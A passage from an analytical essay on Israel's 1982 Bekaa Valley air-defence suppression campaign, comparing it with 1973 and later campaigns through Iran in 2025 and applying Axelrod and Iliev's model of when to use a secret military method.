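In public, Syria barely acknowledged the defeat. According to Hurley, its news agency claimed that Syria shot down 19 Israeli aircraft and lost 14 of its own on 9 June, then shot down six and lost seven the next day. It did not mention damage to the missiles. In private, the defence minister, Mustafa Tlas, told Assad that Israel outclassed the Syrian air force and that the missiles were "useless".

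The CIA memorandum reports that the Syrian military continued to blame its Soviet weapons rather than its own use of them. The CIA inferred that the Syrians were not properly addressing the problem. That inference is fair. The SA-6 had weaknesses that crews could not fix, such as its dependence on one radar vehicle, but its design did not stop them from moving it.

Soviet accounts were just as convenient for the people giving them. The army newspaper *Red Star* interviewed a Syrian airman who described shooting down an Israeli F-15 and called the enemy "subtle". Hurley also repeats a Soviet military joke that the Syrian air force had controllers for departures but none for arrivals. The joke blamed the Syrians rather than the Soviet Union, which had built the missiles and written the doctrine.

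Moscow seems to have been less sure. It sent the first deputy commander of its air defence forces to find out what had gone wrong, then supplied newer missiles and, by Hurley's count, 1,000 to 1,500 advisers. Sending both new missiles and so many of its own men suggests that it probably blamed the equipment as well as the Syrian crews, though it also had political reasons for a visible commitment to Syria.

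A Colonel Dubrov published a more professional assessment in the Soviet air force's monthly journal in 1983, which Lambeth evaluated the next year in RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*. Dubrov focused mainly on the implications of the air battles, so his article bears more directly on the Syrian fighters than on the missile crews.

Das (2022), in *Lessons from the Bekaa Valley*, draws on both Dubrov and Lambeth and concludes that Israel won through a decade of diligence, training and planning. The Syrians were brave, but this did not help them. Das does not think equally careful Syrian planning would have reversed the losses, but he thinks that, combined with some cheap improvements to equipment, it could have given Israel "a bad fright" or even deterred the attack. This explanation supports his argument against Indian reliance on expensive aircraft, but he draws a useful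 distinction between making the attack much more damaging for Israel, which Syria could have done, and winning, which it could not.

### The attack of 7 October 1973

Israel had tried to destroy Syrian missile batteries once before, with much less success, in Operation Model 5 on the Golan front on the second day of the 1973 war. That attack is the natural comparison for judging whether preparation made the difference in 1982.

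The 1973 attack was hurried, but it had been planned in advance. In Finkel's account, the air force had put most of its effort in 1971–73 into preparing to destroy missile batteries and airfields. When the war began, it had one order ready for the Egyptian missiles, Tagar, and another for the Syrian ones, Model 5. It started Tagar on the morning of 7 October. It had attacked only airfields and some guns when the Syrian advance on the Golan forced it to turn north, leaving the Egyptian missiles untouched.

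Under the Model 5 plan, Phantoms were to fly in very low to avoid radar, then climb to medium height near the targets and drop unguided bombs. The plan required accurate positions for the missile batteries, but the air force was working from old photographs and the batteries had since moved. The helicopters that carried its jammers were on the Egyptian front and could not get back in time. Flying low also took the Phantoms over radar-guided guns, which caused most of the damage to the aircraft that returned. Troops on the Golan were also calling for the same aircraft to stop Syrian tanks.

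Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Air Force* describes an operation in which Israel lost six aircraft and destroyed one Syrian battery, which matches most accounts of Model 5. Another ten Phantoms reportedly came back heavily damaged. Israeli losses have also been put at 24 aircraft, but that cannot be right if American officers who visited Israel soon after the war had good figures. They counted only 14 aircraft lost in 272 strike sorties on the whole Golan front by the end of that day. One account lists two crewmen killed and nine captured, which also fits the loss of six two-man Phantoms.

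Peled, the air force commander, told Kissinger two weeks later that the air force had had to work "in reverse order", supporting the army first and attacking the air defences afterwards. He had an obvious interest in blaming circumstances, but his account fits Israel's pre-war plans.

Model 5 supports the claim that an unprepared attack would have gone badly. It also shows that a plan is not enough when its information is out of date. But the comparison is flawed because the Syrians also behaved differently. Their batteries had moved in 1973, while most had not in 1982. The difference in Syrian movement, rather than in Israeli preparation, could therefore explain the two results.

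Israel's hunt for four moving batteries in late June 1982 helps to separate the two causes.

| | Syrian batteries had moved or were moving | Most Syrian batteries had stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel used old positions and had little time** | 7 October 1973: one battery destroyed, six Phantoms lost | No such attack |
| **Israel had current positions and a practised method** | Late June 1982: three of four batteries hit, by Ivry's estimate, after an ambush had cost one Phantom | 9 June 1982: 13 to 19 batteries destroyed, no aircraft lost |

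Israel did far better against moving batteries in 1982 than in 1973, which suggests that its preparation helped in its own right. But it had a harder time against moving batteries than against fixed ones in the same month, so Syria's mistake of leaving batteries in place also mattered. The evidence is thin because the June hunt for moving batteries involved only four, and they no longer had a full network around them.

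The table also does not show which part of the preparation produced the outcome. Between the wars Israel acquired guided bombs, surveillance drones and new fighters. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel gave every fighter a chaff pod and fitted missile-warning systems to every aircraft except some Skyhawks. Israel also trained pilots to evade and attack missile batteries. A Phantom that could release a camera-guided bomb from outside an SA-6's range might have done much better in 1973 even with the same plan, though its crew would still have needed to know where the target was.

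If preparation includes buying and developing weapons, as it does in Ivry's definition, the comparison strongly supports the claim that preparation decided the outcome. The case is weaker for the narrower claim that a year of studying the Bekaa batteries made the difference.

Israel's air force did better against Egyptian missile sites later in October 1973 than it had done on 7 October, with much the same aircraft and weapons, so new technology cannot explain most of the improvement. Jewish Virtual Library credits it with destroying 32 Egyptian sites and damaging 11 during the war. Better planning may explain some of the improvement, but Israeli tanks were also breaking up the missile network from the ground.

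### The change that would have hurt Israel most

If Syria could have corrected only one mistake, frequent movement would probably have hurt Israel most.

Better control of the fighters would have saved Syrian pilots but done Israel little harm. Earlier smoke might have blocked the view of the glide bombs' cameras without obstructing Syrian radars. But crews would have had to light it before they knew an attack was coming and keep it thick for two hours, and it would not have stopped anti-radiation missiles.

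Poor emission control is the strongest rival explanation. If the crews had used their radars less during the year before the attack, Israel would have had fewer recordings for tuning its jammers and missiles. Keeping the radars off on the day would have defeated the anti-radiation missiles, but glide bombs could still have hit any battery that stayed where Israel had photographed it. Radar silence protects a battery much better if the enemy does not know where it is, which is why Serbian crews in 1999 combined emission control with frequent moves.

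Moving the batteries would also have made it harder to meet Ivry's condition that Israel know every battery's position before it attacked. Suppose the batteries moved every night and Israel had a 90 per cent chance of knowing where any given one was at any moment. If the chances were independent, Israel would know all 19 positions only about one time in seven. At 99 per cent, it would know them all about five times in six. Israel had so few drones that its chance of locating each battery could well have been closer to 90 per cent, and dummies at the abandoned sites would have lowered it further.

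Ivry would then have had to wait or attack with gaps in his knowledge. Waiting would have been risky because the ceasefire with Syria came only 46 hours after the attack began. However, the attack helped bring about the ceasefire, and diplomacy might have moved more slowly without it. Attacking with gaps would have meant sending aircraft near batteries that nobody had found.

Moving the batteries would have left Syrian troops with less protection, because a battery on the road cannot fire. The older SA-2s and SA-3s were also much harder to move. The hunt in late June suggests that Israel would still have found most of the moving batteries eventually. It would probably have needed several days and lost a few aircraft doing so, when the army wanted air support at once.

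## When a secret method is worth using

On the evening of 9 June, Ivry invited former air force commanders to a briefing on the attack. He recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that he heard one fair criticism, which was that Israel had exposed its new weapon systems by using them in a limited operation, and the enemy could now prepare countermeasures for a real war. Ivry had worried about the same thing before the invasion.

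The air force had built its system for a full war with Syria. If Syria learned enough from its defeat in Lebanon, Israel might have to fight that war without its best method.

Ivry answers that some exposure was unavoidable, because a successful attack shows everyone that the attacker can destroy the missiles. Israel could only try to hide its method. He also thinks the exposure was justified because the display deterred Syria. In his view, an air force that decides to attack missile batteries should use its best means, because a better result deters more.

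### The story about the radar aircraft

Israel hid its method partly by publishing a misleading explanation. Ivry writes that the air force publicised the success of the E-2C Hawkeye, an American-built radar aircraft, as a cover story for "other air activity". Some countries came to believe that the E-2C was the main reason for the victory, but Ivry says it had many difficulties over land because its makers had designed it for the sea. Land usually returns stronger and more varied radar echoes than water, which makes a low-flying aircraft harder to pick out. Ivry adds that Israel later "made every effort to sell" the E-2C.

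Kopp (1983), in *Why Australia Needs an Airborne Early Warning Capability*, credited the E-2C with the "decisive edge" in the war. In Kopp's account, several E-2Cs circled off the coast, detected Syrian radars as soon as they were switched on, and passed the radars' positions to waiting squadrons. The E-2Cs also tracked Syrian fighters that were still taxiing. Kopp contrasted this with the Falklands war of the same year, in which the Royal Navy had no such aircraft and lost ships to low-flying attackers. He concluded that Australia should buy the E-2C.

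Part of this may be true. The E-2C also carries a passive receiver that Kopp says can identify other radars up to 500 nautical miles (about 930 kilometres) away. Echoes from the ground do not disturb this receiver, so the aircraft could have helped to locate batteries even if its own radar struggled. Australia also has a lot of sea to watch, so the purchase might have been sensible anyway. But the Bekaa was poor evidence for it, because Kopp could not tell how much of the published story Israel had shaped.

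Seale's American source instead credited a US radar aircraft, which he placed about 150 miles off the Lebanese coast. Ivry does not name the activity that the E-2C story concealed, and the only evidence that it was American help is this one anonymous source, whose loss figures are doubtful. The E-2C story was still being repeated in May 2026, when MiGFlug, an aviation website, published an account in which an E-2C fifty miles away relays the positions of Syrian radars to strike aircraft.

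All this makes it harder for outsiders to learn from the battle. *The Sixth Arab-Israeli Conflict* (1982) drew lessons for American defence planning in August, within two months of the attack, while warning against drawing "large lessons from little wars". Agreement among such studies means little if they all relied on what Israel chose to publish. A claim deserves more trust if it comes from evidence that Israel did not control, as with the American imagery analysts' report on fingerprinting, or if it goes against the speaker's interest, as with Ivry's complaint about an aircraft his own service had bought. But one activity is still unnamed, so every published list of the method's components may be incomplete, which limits how confidently anyone can copy the attack or say which device decided it.

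A cover story can also help the side that tells it to use the method again, since an enemy that blames its defeat on the wrong device may spend money on countering that device. It is not clear that Syria or the Soviet Union did this. Kopp expected Moscow to speed up work on its own radar aircraft, but an editor's note from 2005 calls his forecast optimistic about the Soviet capacity to adapt.

### Axelrod's die

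In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treats double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as resources for surprise. Using one usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for a more important occasion.

Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die, where the number rolled represents the stakes. A player who uses the surprise on any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six produces an average loss of $3. All six averages in his example fit a rule in which the player wins twice the number rolled when he uses the surprise and loses the number rolled each time he holds back. A player waiting for a six sits through an average of five lower rolls, which represent lesser crises, and loses an average of $3 on each before winning $12.

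In such a game, the owner's best plan is to use the resource when the stakes reach a set threshold and save it when they are lower. Axelrod proved that no other kind of rule does better in this type of model, but the proof does not extend to a broader class of models in which the present situation can affect the next one.

### The value of keeping a secret

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They allow for a resource that may survive being used. Their model has five quantities:

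- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows the present stakes and how likely various future stakes are, but not when they will occur.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use the resource.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it.
- Reusability, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period after use. Axelrod and Iliev call this "stealth".
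- The discount, w, is the present value of one unit gained a period later. They suggest about 0.9 for a year.

Let V be the value of holding the resource before the owner knows this period's stakes. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and G their average when they do. With probability p, the owner uses the resource, gains G and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next period, for a total of G + wSV. Otherwise the owner waits, which is worth wPV. Putting these together gives

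V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

Moving the terms with V to the left and dividing gives

V = pG / (1 − w[pS + (1 − p)P]).

The square bracket is the overall chance that the resource survives the period. Axelrod and Iliev multiply out the denominator and write it as (1 − wP) + pw(P − S). Their printed results also match this formula. With a die, P = 0.8, S = 0.4, w = 0.9 and a threshold of three, p is two thirds and G is 4.5, so V is 3 divided by 0.52, or 5.77, as in their table.

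The same equation gives a rule for any given day. Using the resource at stakes s is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the future value they expect to lose by exposing it. If using the resource does not make it less likely to survive, the owner loses no future value and has no reason to wait.

### A worked example

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the method always ruins it, so S = 0. The table shows the value of each threshold for a method that stays effective for a long time if unused and for one that quickly becomes obsolete.

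| Use the method on a roll of | Chance, p | Average gain, G | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 3.85 | **3.60** |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | **4.20** | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

With P = 0.9, the owner should wait for a four or more. At that threshold, pG is 2.5 and the denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.595, which gives a value of 4.20. Exposing the method then gives up 0.81 × 4.20, or about 3.4, in future value, so using it on a three is not quite worthwhile. With P = 0.5, the owner should act on a two or more, because a method that will probably be useless next year is not worth saving.

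In this example, waiting too long loses more value than acting too soon. With P = 0.9, an owner who uses the method on any roll gives up about a sixth of its best value, while one who waits for a six gives up more than a quarter. This can reverse when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev consider a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same P, S and w, using the method at once gives up about 40 per cent of its best value, while waiting for the top roll gives up only about 6 per cent.

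### Two cases from the model's authors

Axelrod and Iliev think that in 2010 China too early used an advantage that worked like a secret method. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China, which supplied 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, stopped exporting these materials, which are needed for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. Reusability was low, because Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Persistence was high, because China's hold on the market would probably have lasted for years if nobody had noticed the danger. China tried to limit the exposure by never admitting a political motive, much as Israel publicised the E-2C, but the timing made the motive clear.

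As in the China case, Israel's success in the Bekaa revealed its capability. But other countries could respond to China by opening mines, while Syria had to retrain crews and change how it ran its air defences.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is their example of a resource to use soon. They infer that its persistence was low because it depended on four unknown software flaws, and fixing any one of them might disable it. The logic is sound, but their own figures do not support low persistence. They report that researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws within three years. At that rate, all four flaws would escape rediscovery for a year more than nine times in ten. The flaws in Stuxnet may have been easier to find, but the mismatch shows that persistence is hard to estimate even with data.

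### The model in June 1982

Applying the model to the Bekaa means guessing every input. For example, one period could be a year, and the stakes could be two for the threat to reconnaissance flights in spring 1981, four for the invasion of June 1982 and six for a full war with Syria. The air force could have ranked these stakes, but it could hardly have estimated their size.

The method seems to have stayed effective for years, since Israel had parts of it working by 1976 and Syria still had no answer six years later. However, Syrian gunners had seen the drones and shot some down, and just before the attack Ivry learned that Syria was about to change its air defences. The method also needed several parts to work together. If four essential parts each had a 90 per cent chance of staying effective for a year, the chance of all four doing so would be only about two in three.

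Reusability is easier to judge in hindsight, and nobody on 9 June could have known what would follow. Israel's success against moving batteries later that month suggests that S was well above zero, although Syria's recovery then changed the conditions.

The next table shows what the model implies for a roll of four, with w = 0.9. That roll is worth 4 on the ordinary die and 8 on the die whose payoffs double.

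| Guesses | Stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0.9, S = 0 | Attack | Wait |
| P = 0.9, S = 0.5 | Attack | Wait, narrowly |
| P = 0.9, S = 0.6 | Attack | Attack, narrowly |
| P = 0.5, S = 0 | Attack | Attack |

The criticism Ivry heard is therefore right only if a real war would matter several times as much as the campaign in Lebanon, and if exposure would seriously weaken a method that would otherwise have stayed effective.

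The chance of a real war also matters. If a die sets the stakes each year, the highest stakes come up about once in six years. Israel fought major wars with neighbouring states in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, so the former commanders had seen wars at roughly that rate. But Egypt had since made peace. Suppose Israel could gain 8 by attacking now or wait for a war worth 32, with P = 0.9 and S = 0. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of that war is above about one in thirteen each year. The chance of a full war with Syria alone was plausibly lower, which supports Ivry's position, though this is easier to say now that we know no such war came.

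The air force also could not have saved everything for later. Axelrod notes that the stakes depend on how relevant a resource is to the event. Hoarding the marked photographs of the Bekaa would have been pointless, while the command cell would have remained useful even if Syria had known all about it. Exposure mainly threatened the methods between these extremes, such as the decoys, the timing of the jamming and the bombs with cameras. The loss that worried the former commanders was real, but it affected only part of Israel's preparation.

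Waiting also assumes the owner will be able to use the method when the stakes are highest. A surprise attack like the one in October 1973 might have wrecked a plan saved for a full war, whereas in June 1982 Ivry could choose the day and hour of the attack.

The earlier delay is easier to justify under the model. In April 1981, when Begin first wanted to strike, the stakes were only a two on this scale. If P was 0.9, waiting was the better choice under all three guesses about S in the table, though Israel's reasons for waiting had nothing to do with secrecy.

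### Showing a capability in order to deter

Ivry defended the attack mainly as a deterrent. Axelrod and Iliev's formula includes what the owner gains by using a resource and the chance of using it again, but they leave deterrence to future research. If the attack made Syria less willing to fight, it also reduced the chance of the larger war for which the critic wanted to save the method. If deterrence had failed, Israel would have faced that war with a method Syria had already seen.

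In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a dilemma in long peacetime rivalries: revealing a secret capability invites countermeasures, but hiding it leaves rivals unimpressed by the state's real strength. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they can potentially duplicate it, and when the enemy may not be able to respond. Israel could reasonably hope that Syria would be unable to respond, since Syrian crews had kept the same habits for a year.

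A demonstration is harder to dismiss than a boast. Begin boasted publicly in 1980 about destroying the Syrian batteries, but Syria still moved missiles into the Bekaa the following spring.

A government can show a capability without using it up. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how governments can reveal some things about a new weapon and conceal others, with American aircraft such as the B-2 bomber among its cases. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* finds that states may reveal secrets in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Israel's reasons in 1982 were different because it was already fighting and had a military use for the method, so deterrence was an added benefit.

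Using a secret method can also show its owner whether it works. Many people had doubted that aircraft could beat air defences like Syria's, but according to the CIA memorandum of 1984, the war validated Israel's new tactics, equipment and doctrine. The formula treats the gain as known, so it leaves out the value of learning whether the method works.

### Losses, and enemies who learn early

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely. In a heated political debate, they argue, people regard every situation as high-stakes. That makes a threshold rule hard to apply in practice. Sharon, for example, wanted a deeper advance into Lebanon, so he had a strong incentive to give the danger from the missiles the highest rating.

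Paulson and Griffin also criticise the model for leaving out losses that follow from using a resource. In 1982 these would include the later arrival of Soviet crews and long-range missiles in Syria. When they add losses and assume that gains stay constant or fade, the best choice is to use the resource immediately or never. They also ran 10,000 simulations with unpredictable gains and recorded the best moment to use the resource in each. But they picked that moment after seeing the whole run, which no commander can do, so the simulations are a poor guide to when to act.

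Their objection that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's is stronger. Israel was at war by 7 June 1982, so Ivry could expect the stakes to be just as high on the 9th. He also made a timing decision when he waited a day for the Syrian batteries to settle, but a model that sets the stakes with a new roll of a die each period cannot represent that decision. Axelrod and Iliev concede that the dependence would matter over very short intervals.

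In the model, persistence is also a fixed number, but in practice it depends partly on the enemy. Syria could have started moving its batteries after seeing a drone, without waiting for an attack. Each reconnaissance flight improved Israel's method but gave Syria another hint of it. The stakes in the model are set by the roll of a die, but in a real conflict both sides can raise them, as Israel did by invading and Syria did by sending more batteries.

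The model's most useful implication for a defender is that quiet periods are misleading. An enemy with a good secret method has reason to hide it while the stakes are low, so Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens in those periods. Axelrod had suggested in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. The Syrian crews had learned little from a year of slow drone flights about what Israel was saving for a war.

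## The same method against other defenders, 1991 to 2026

The former commander who criticised Ivry in 1982 feared that Israel had given its best method away. The strongest version of this claim is that the method works only against a defender who does not know about it. After 9 June 1982 any air defence force could read about the use of drones, decoys and jamming in the Bekaa, so if the claim is true, later attackers who tried the same method should have failed.

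The method is to find the radars beforehand, blind the crews or provoke them into transmitting, destroy the radars first, and keep watching to see what has survived. Later attackers used different devices, and some skipped parts of the method. The standard for comparison is the Bekaa, where Israel hit ten of the 19 batteries within ten minutes and destroyed all 19 within two hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Wars of Eighty-Two* (2007). This may be the source of Clary's ten-minute figure.

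### Iraq, January 1991

The American-led attack on Iraq in 1991 came closest to a repeat of the Bekaa. Iraq had much the same equipment and doctrine as the Soviet Union, and Australian Aviation's *Desert Storm Analysis* calls Iraq's air defences probably the most lethal outside the Warsaw Pact. The US defence department's report on the war, quoted by the air power website From Balloons to Drones, describes the network around Baghdad as denser than those around most Eastern European cities in the Cold War. Both judgements come from countries in the winning coalition, which had some reason to rate Iraq's defences highly.

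NATO had spent much of the Cold War locating and recording Warsaw Pact radars in Europe. Many of the aircraft that had done this work flew to the Gulf, where their crews found similar defences. The crews still had to locate the Iraqi radars, and had more than five months to do it between the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the first air attack on 17 January 1991.

The US Air Force also formed a unit to launch decoys, using the BQM-74, a small jet drone built as a practice target. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on arms control, recounts that the air force wanted to launch the drones from the ground, which nobody had done with this type, so the unit had to find trucks to carry the launch equipment. Five transport aircraft flew 40 drones and 26 trucks to Saudi Arabia in great secrecy. The idea of provoking radars with drones had been public for nine years by then, so the Americans needed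 to hide only that they were about to use it, and when.

On the first night the unit launched 37 drones, most of them in groups of three, as a diversion for the second wave of attacks. According to the website dstorm.eu, they flew more than 500 kilometres at 630 kilometres an hour and then circled Baghdad for up to 20 minutes. Iraqi fighters intercepted one group, leaving 34 drones that arrived. When Iraqi crews searched for them with radar, coalition aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. The website's report that the missiles destroyed the radars immediately is probably overstated, because a pilot who sees a signal stop cannot easily tell whether the radar was destroyed or switched off.

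The coalition's first aim, according to Lambeth's article for the Royal Air Force, was to knock out the radar-guided missiles that reached medium and high altitude, so that its aircraft could fly safely above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres). It largely succeeded, but Iraqi guns and heat-seeking missiles remained dangerous lower down. Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority* cites a finding by American government auditors that two thirds of the US Air Force aircraft shot down in the war were flying below 12,000 feet. The US Navy had faced the same problem over Lebanon in 1983.

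Lambeth (1992), in *Desert Storm and Its Meaning*, found that Russian analysts had publicly admitted serious vulnerabilities in the Soviet concept of integrated, overlapping air defences. Few Russians, however, would say openly that their own forces would have done as badly as Iraq's. Lambeth compares the air campaign to a laboratory test of the American and Soviet ways of war. The comparison is a little generous, since one side had far more aircraft and much better training, which a laboratory test would have held equal.

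Iraq's defeat in 1991 is strong evidence against the claim that the method works only while it is secret. One could reply that Iraq had the chance to learn from the Bekaa but did not take it. Serbia had learned from it by 1999.

### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo. DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists three SA-2 battalions, 16 SA-3 battalions and about 25 SA-6 batteries on the Serbian side. Syria had used the same three missile types in the Bekaa 17 years earlier. Serbia also had 1,850 anti-aircraft guns and about 10,000 shoulder-fired missiles.

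The Serbs had studied Iraq's defeat, according to Air Power Australia, and decided to preserve their defences for a long campaign. Lambeth's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (RAND, 2002), on the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), reports that Serbian crews spread out, moved often and switched on their radars selectively. SA-6 crews would fire and drive away before NATO could respond. NATO exchanged fire with SA-6 batteries more than with any other type, the US Air Force Materiel Command reports.

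NATO fired 743 HARMs, the standard American anti-radiation missile, or about 17 for each of the 44 radar-guided units on the DVIDS list. In the Bekaa, Israel fired about 48 anti-radiation missiles at 19 batteries, or two or three each, if the figure on Weapons and Warfare is right. Many Serbian batteries survived NATO's heavier fire, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses* describes the number still active as unknown.

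According to the magazine, switching a radar off late is a poor defence against a HARM, because the missile keeps flying towards the radar's last known position and arrives before a vehicle can drive away. A crew does better to keep its radar off from the start. The HARM's warhead is small, though, so a hit on the radar vehicle leaves the launchers and missiles intact for use with another radar.

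Without using decoys, NATO could still make Serbian crews transmit. A battery can keep its own radar off as long as its crew gets warning of approaching aircraft from early-warning radars elsewhere. According to Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, jamming the early-warning radars sometimes forced crews to turn on their fire-control radars, which exposed them to HARMs. The Serbs limited the damage by using their fire-control radars as little as possible.

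Serbian missiles shot down two aircraft, one of them an F-117 stealth bomber, and crews were still launching missiles on the last day. NATO never fully neutralised the network and had to keep using a large share of its daily flights to suppress it. But the SA-6 crews, who did much of the shooting, got no confirmed kills. NATO was able to bomb the targets it chose, and Serbian forces left Kosovo. The Serbs saved their batteries largely by not using them, which was easier than it would have been for Syria in 1982 because no enemy army was advancing on the troops those batteries protected.

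### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia over the Nagorno-Karabakh region. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones, which stay in the air for many hours and carry small missiles, and Israeli Harops, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, mentions the many online videos of these drones destroying Armenian air defences, including parts of the S-300, a Russian system much more capable than the SA-6. Azerbaijan also reportedly flew old, unpiloted aircraft as decoys.

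The institute thinks the videos mostly publicised an old practice, since Israel and later the United States had used drones to find air defence sites since the 1970s. The main change was that the drone could now attack the site itself. In the Bekaa, a drone crew found the battery, a team marked it on a photograph, and a Phantom dropped the bomb. A Harop both finds the battery and strikes it, so a defender who moves soon after a drone appears may still be too late. An air force with few modern aircraft can also afford Harops.

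However, videos are poor evidence of how well a campaign went. Azerbaijan published them to advertise its success and had no reason to publish the misses. They prove that drones destroyed particular launchers and radars, but not what share of the Armenian network was lost or whether its crews had been careless.

### Ukraine, February 2022

Russia began its invasion of Ukraine with a large attack on air defences. *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper by the American research institute CSIS, compares this campaign with Israel's in 2025. It reports that Russia launched more than 200 short-range ballistic missiles in the first week and flew about 140 sorties a day. Russia attacked more than 100 air defence targets in the first 72 hours and struck more than three quarters of all Ukrainian air defence sites within days.

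Yet about 90 per cent of Ukraine's mobile systems survived. The two figures are compatible because a missile can hit a site after the battery has left. American warnings had prompted the Ukrainians to move most of their mobile batteries in the hours before the attack. Some of the sites Russia hit had been empty for years.

Russia could not correct its mistakes quickly. Its staff drew up target plans every 24 hours, but a battery could move in much less time. They sometimes left a battery's old position on the list alongside the new one. They also seem to have assumed that every strike had worked, whereas Ivry had demanded two separate confirmations for each battery. Jamming helped at first, but it disrupted Russian ground troops' radios so badly that Russia cut it back. Most strike aircraft flew alone, and few carried both anti-radiation missiles and bombs.

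Ukrainian crews "blinked" their radars on and off to evade anti-radiation missiles. Their Buk launchers, successors to the SA-6, each carry a radar, so Ukraine could send them out singly to ambush aircraft. An SA-6 launcher cannot do this, because it depends on the battery's one radar vehicle. Ukraine also added soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles to the Buk teams, so Russian pilots had to choose between flying high, where the Buks could detect them, and flying low, where the soldiers could see them. Meanwhile, Ukrainian fighters held off the Russians until the missile units had recovered.

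By the ninth day Ukraine had partly rebuilt its air defence network, and by early April Russia had almost stopped sending aircraft into Ukrainian-held airspace. Russia had therefore gained a few days of freedom over parts of the country, far short of a decisive win.

Russia was more at fault than the method. It attacked without current positions, damage assessment or coordinated strikes, and its attack looks more like Israel's Model 5 in 1973 than like the Bekaa. CSIS also warns against giving the Ukrainian tactics all the credit. Launchers popping up individually might have failed against Israel's large, mixed formations, and a connected network might have done better.

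### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, mainly to damage its nuclear and missile programmes, and Israeli aircraft had to fly safely over a country more than 1,000 kilometres away. Israel had practised against the S-300, Iran's best air-defence system, since 2007, and had begun destroying Iran's S-300s in April 2024, when it hit the radar of a battery near Isfahan. After it struck again in October, anonymous officials said that all the remaining S-300s were gone. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) finds little hard evidence for this but notes that most of the S-300 sites stood empty afterwards.

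According to JINSA's *Operation Rising Lion* (2025), Israel staged manoeuvres every night for two weeks without attacking, until Iranian forces expected another false alarm. JINSA, an American organisation that promotes military ties with Israel, interviewed Israeli commanders for the study. Ewig saw the same trick in the Israeli army's exercises before June 1982, and it apparently worked again 43 years later.

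In a new tactic for the opening, Israeli agents attacked air defences from close by with drones and missiles they had smuggled into Iran. A long-range battery can fight an aircraft that approaches from far away, but it cannot defend itself against small drones that take off a few kilometres from its radar. Other strikes in the first minutes killed the commanders of Iran's air defence and missile forces.

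The rest more closely resembled the 1982 operation. Drones circled for up to 15 hours, and Iranian crews fired at them, which used up missiles and gave away hidden positions. F-35 stealth fighters flew ahead of the other aircraft, detected radars as crews switched them on, and passed on their positions. In 1982 a Boeing 707 had done much of this work. Israel announced on the fourth day that it controlled the air. *La fureur tombée du ciel*, a study by Noël and Tenenbaum (2026) for the French institute Ifri, reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 70 Iranian missile systems.

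Israel flew 1,495 strike sorties with manned aircraft and lost none. It lost ten drones, eight of them to Iranian missiles. JINSA counts two missile launches at manned aircraft, while an Israeli F-16 navigator quoted by Noël and Tenenbaum said there were none. A senior Israeli officer attributed the lack of losses and breakdowns to some sort of "divine intervention", much as Ivry had called his own result mainly luck. Luck explains less here because there were many more flights. If each sortie had carried a one in 500 risk of losing the aircraft, the chance of losing none in 1,495 sorties would have been one in twenty. The average risk was therefore probably lower, though the first flights must have been more dangerous than the later ones.

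Analysts who studied footage of an Iranian command centre near Natanz concluded that Iran's early-warning radars and missile batteries were already poorly connected before Israel attacked, so crews lost time handing targets from one system to another. Israel destroyed early-warning radars first. According to CSIS, Iran also dispersed and moved its air defences much less than Ukraine had. But moving under constant observation was dangerous. JINSA reports that Israel spotted air defence units on their way to reinforce Tehran and destroyed them before they could set up.

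Iran lost even though it must have known the method. The Bekaa operation was widely studied, Israel had attacked Iranian air defences twice in the previous 14 months, and Israeli planners noticed that Iran had adapted its responses to those attacks.

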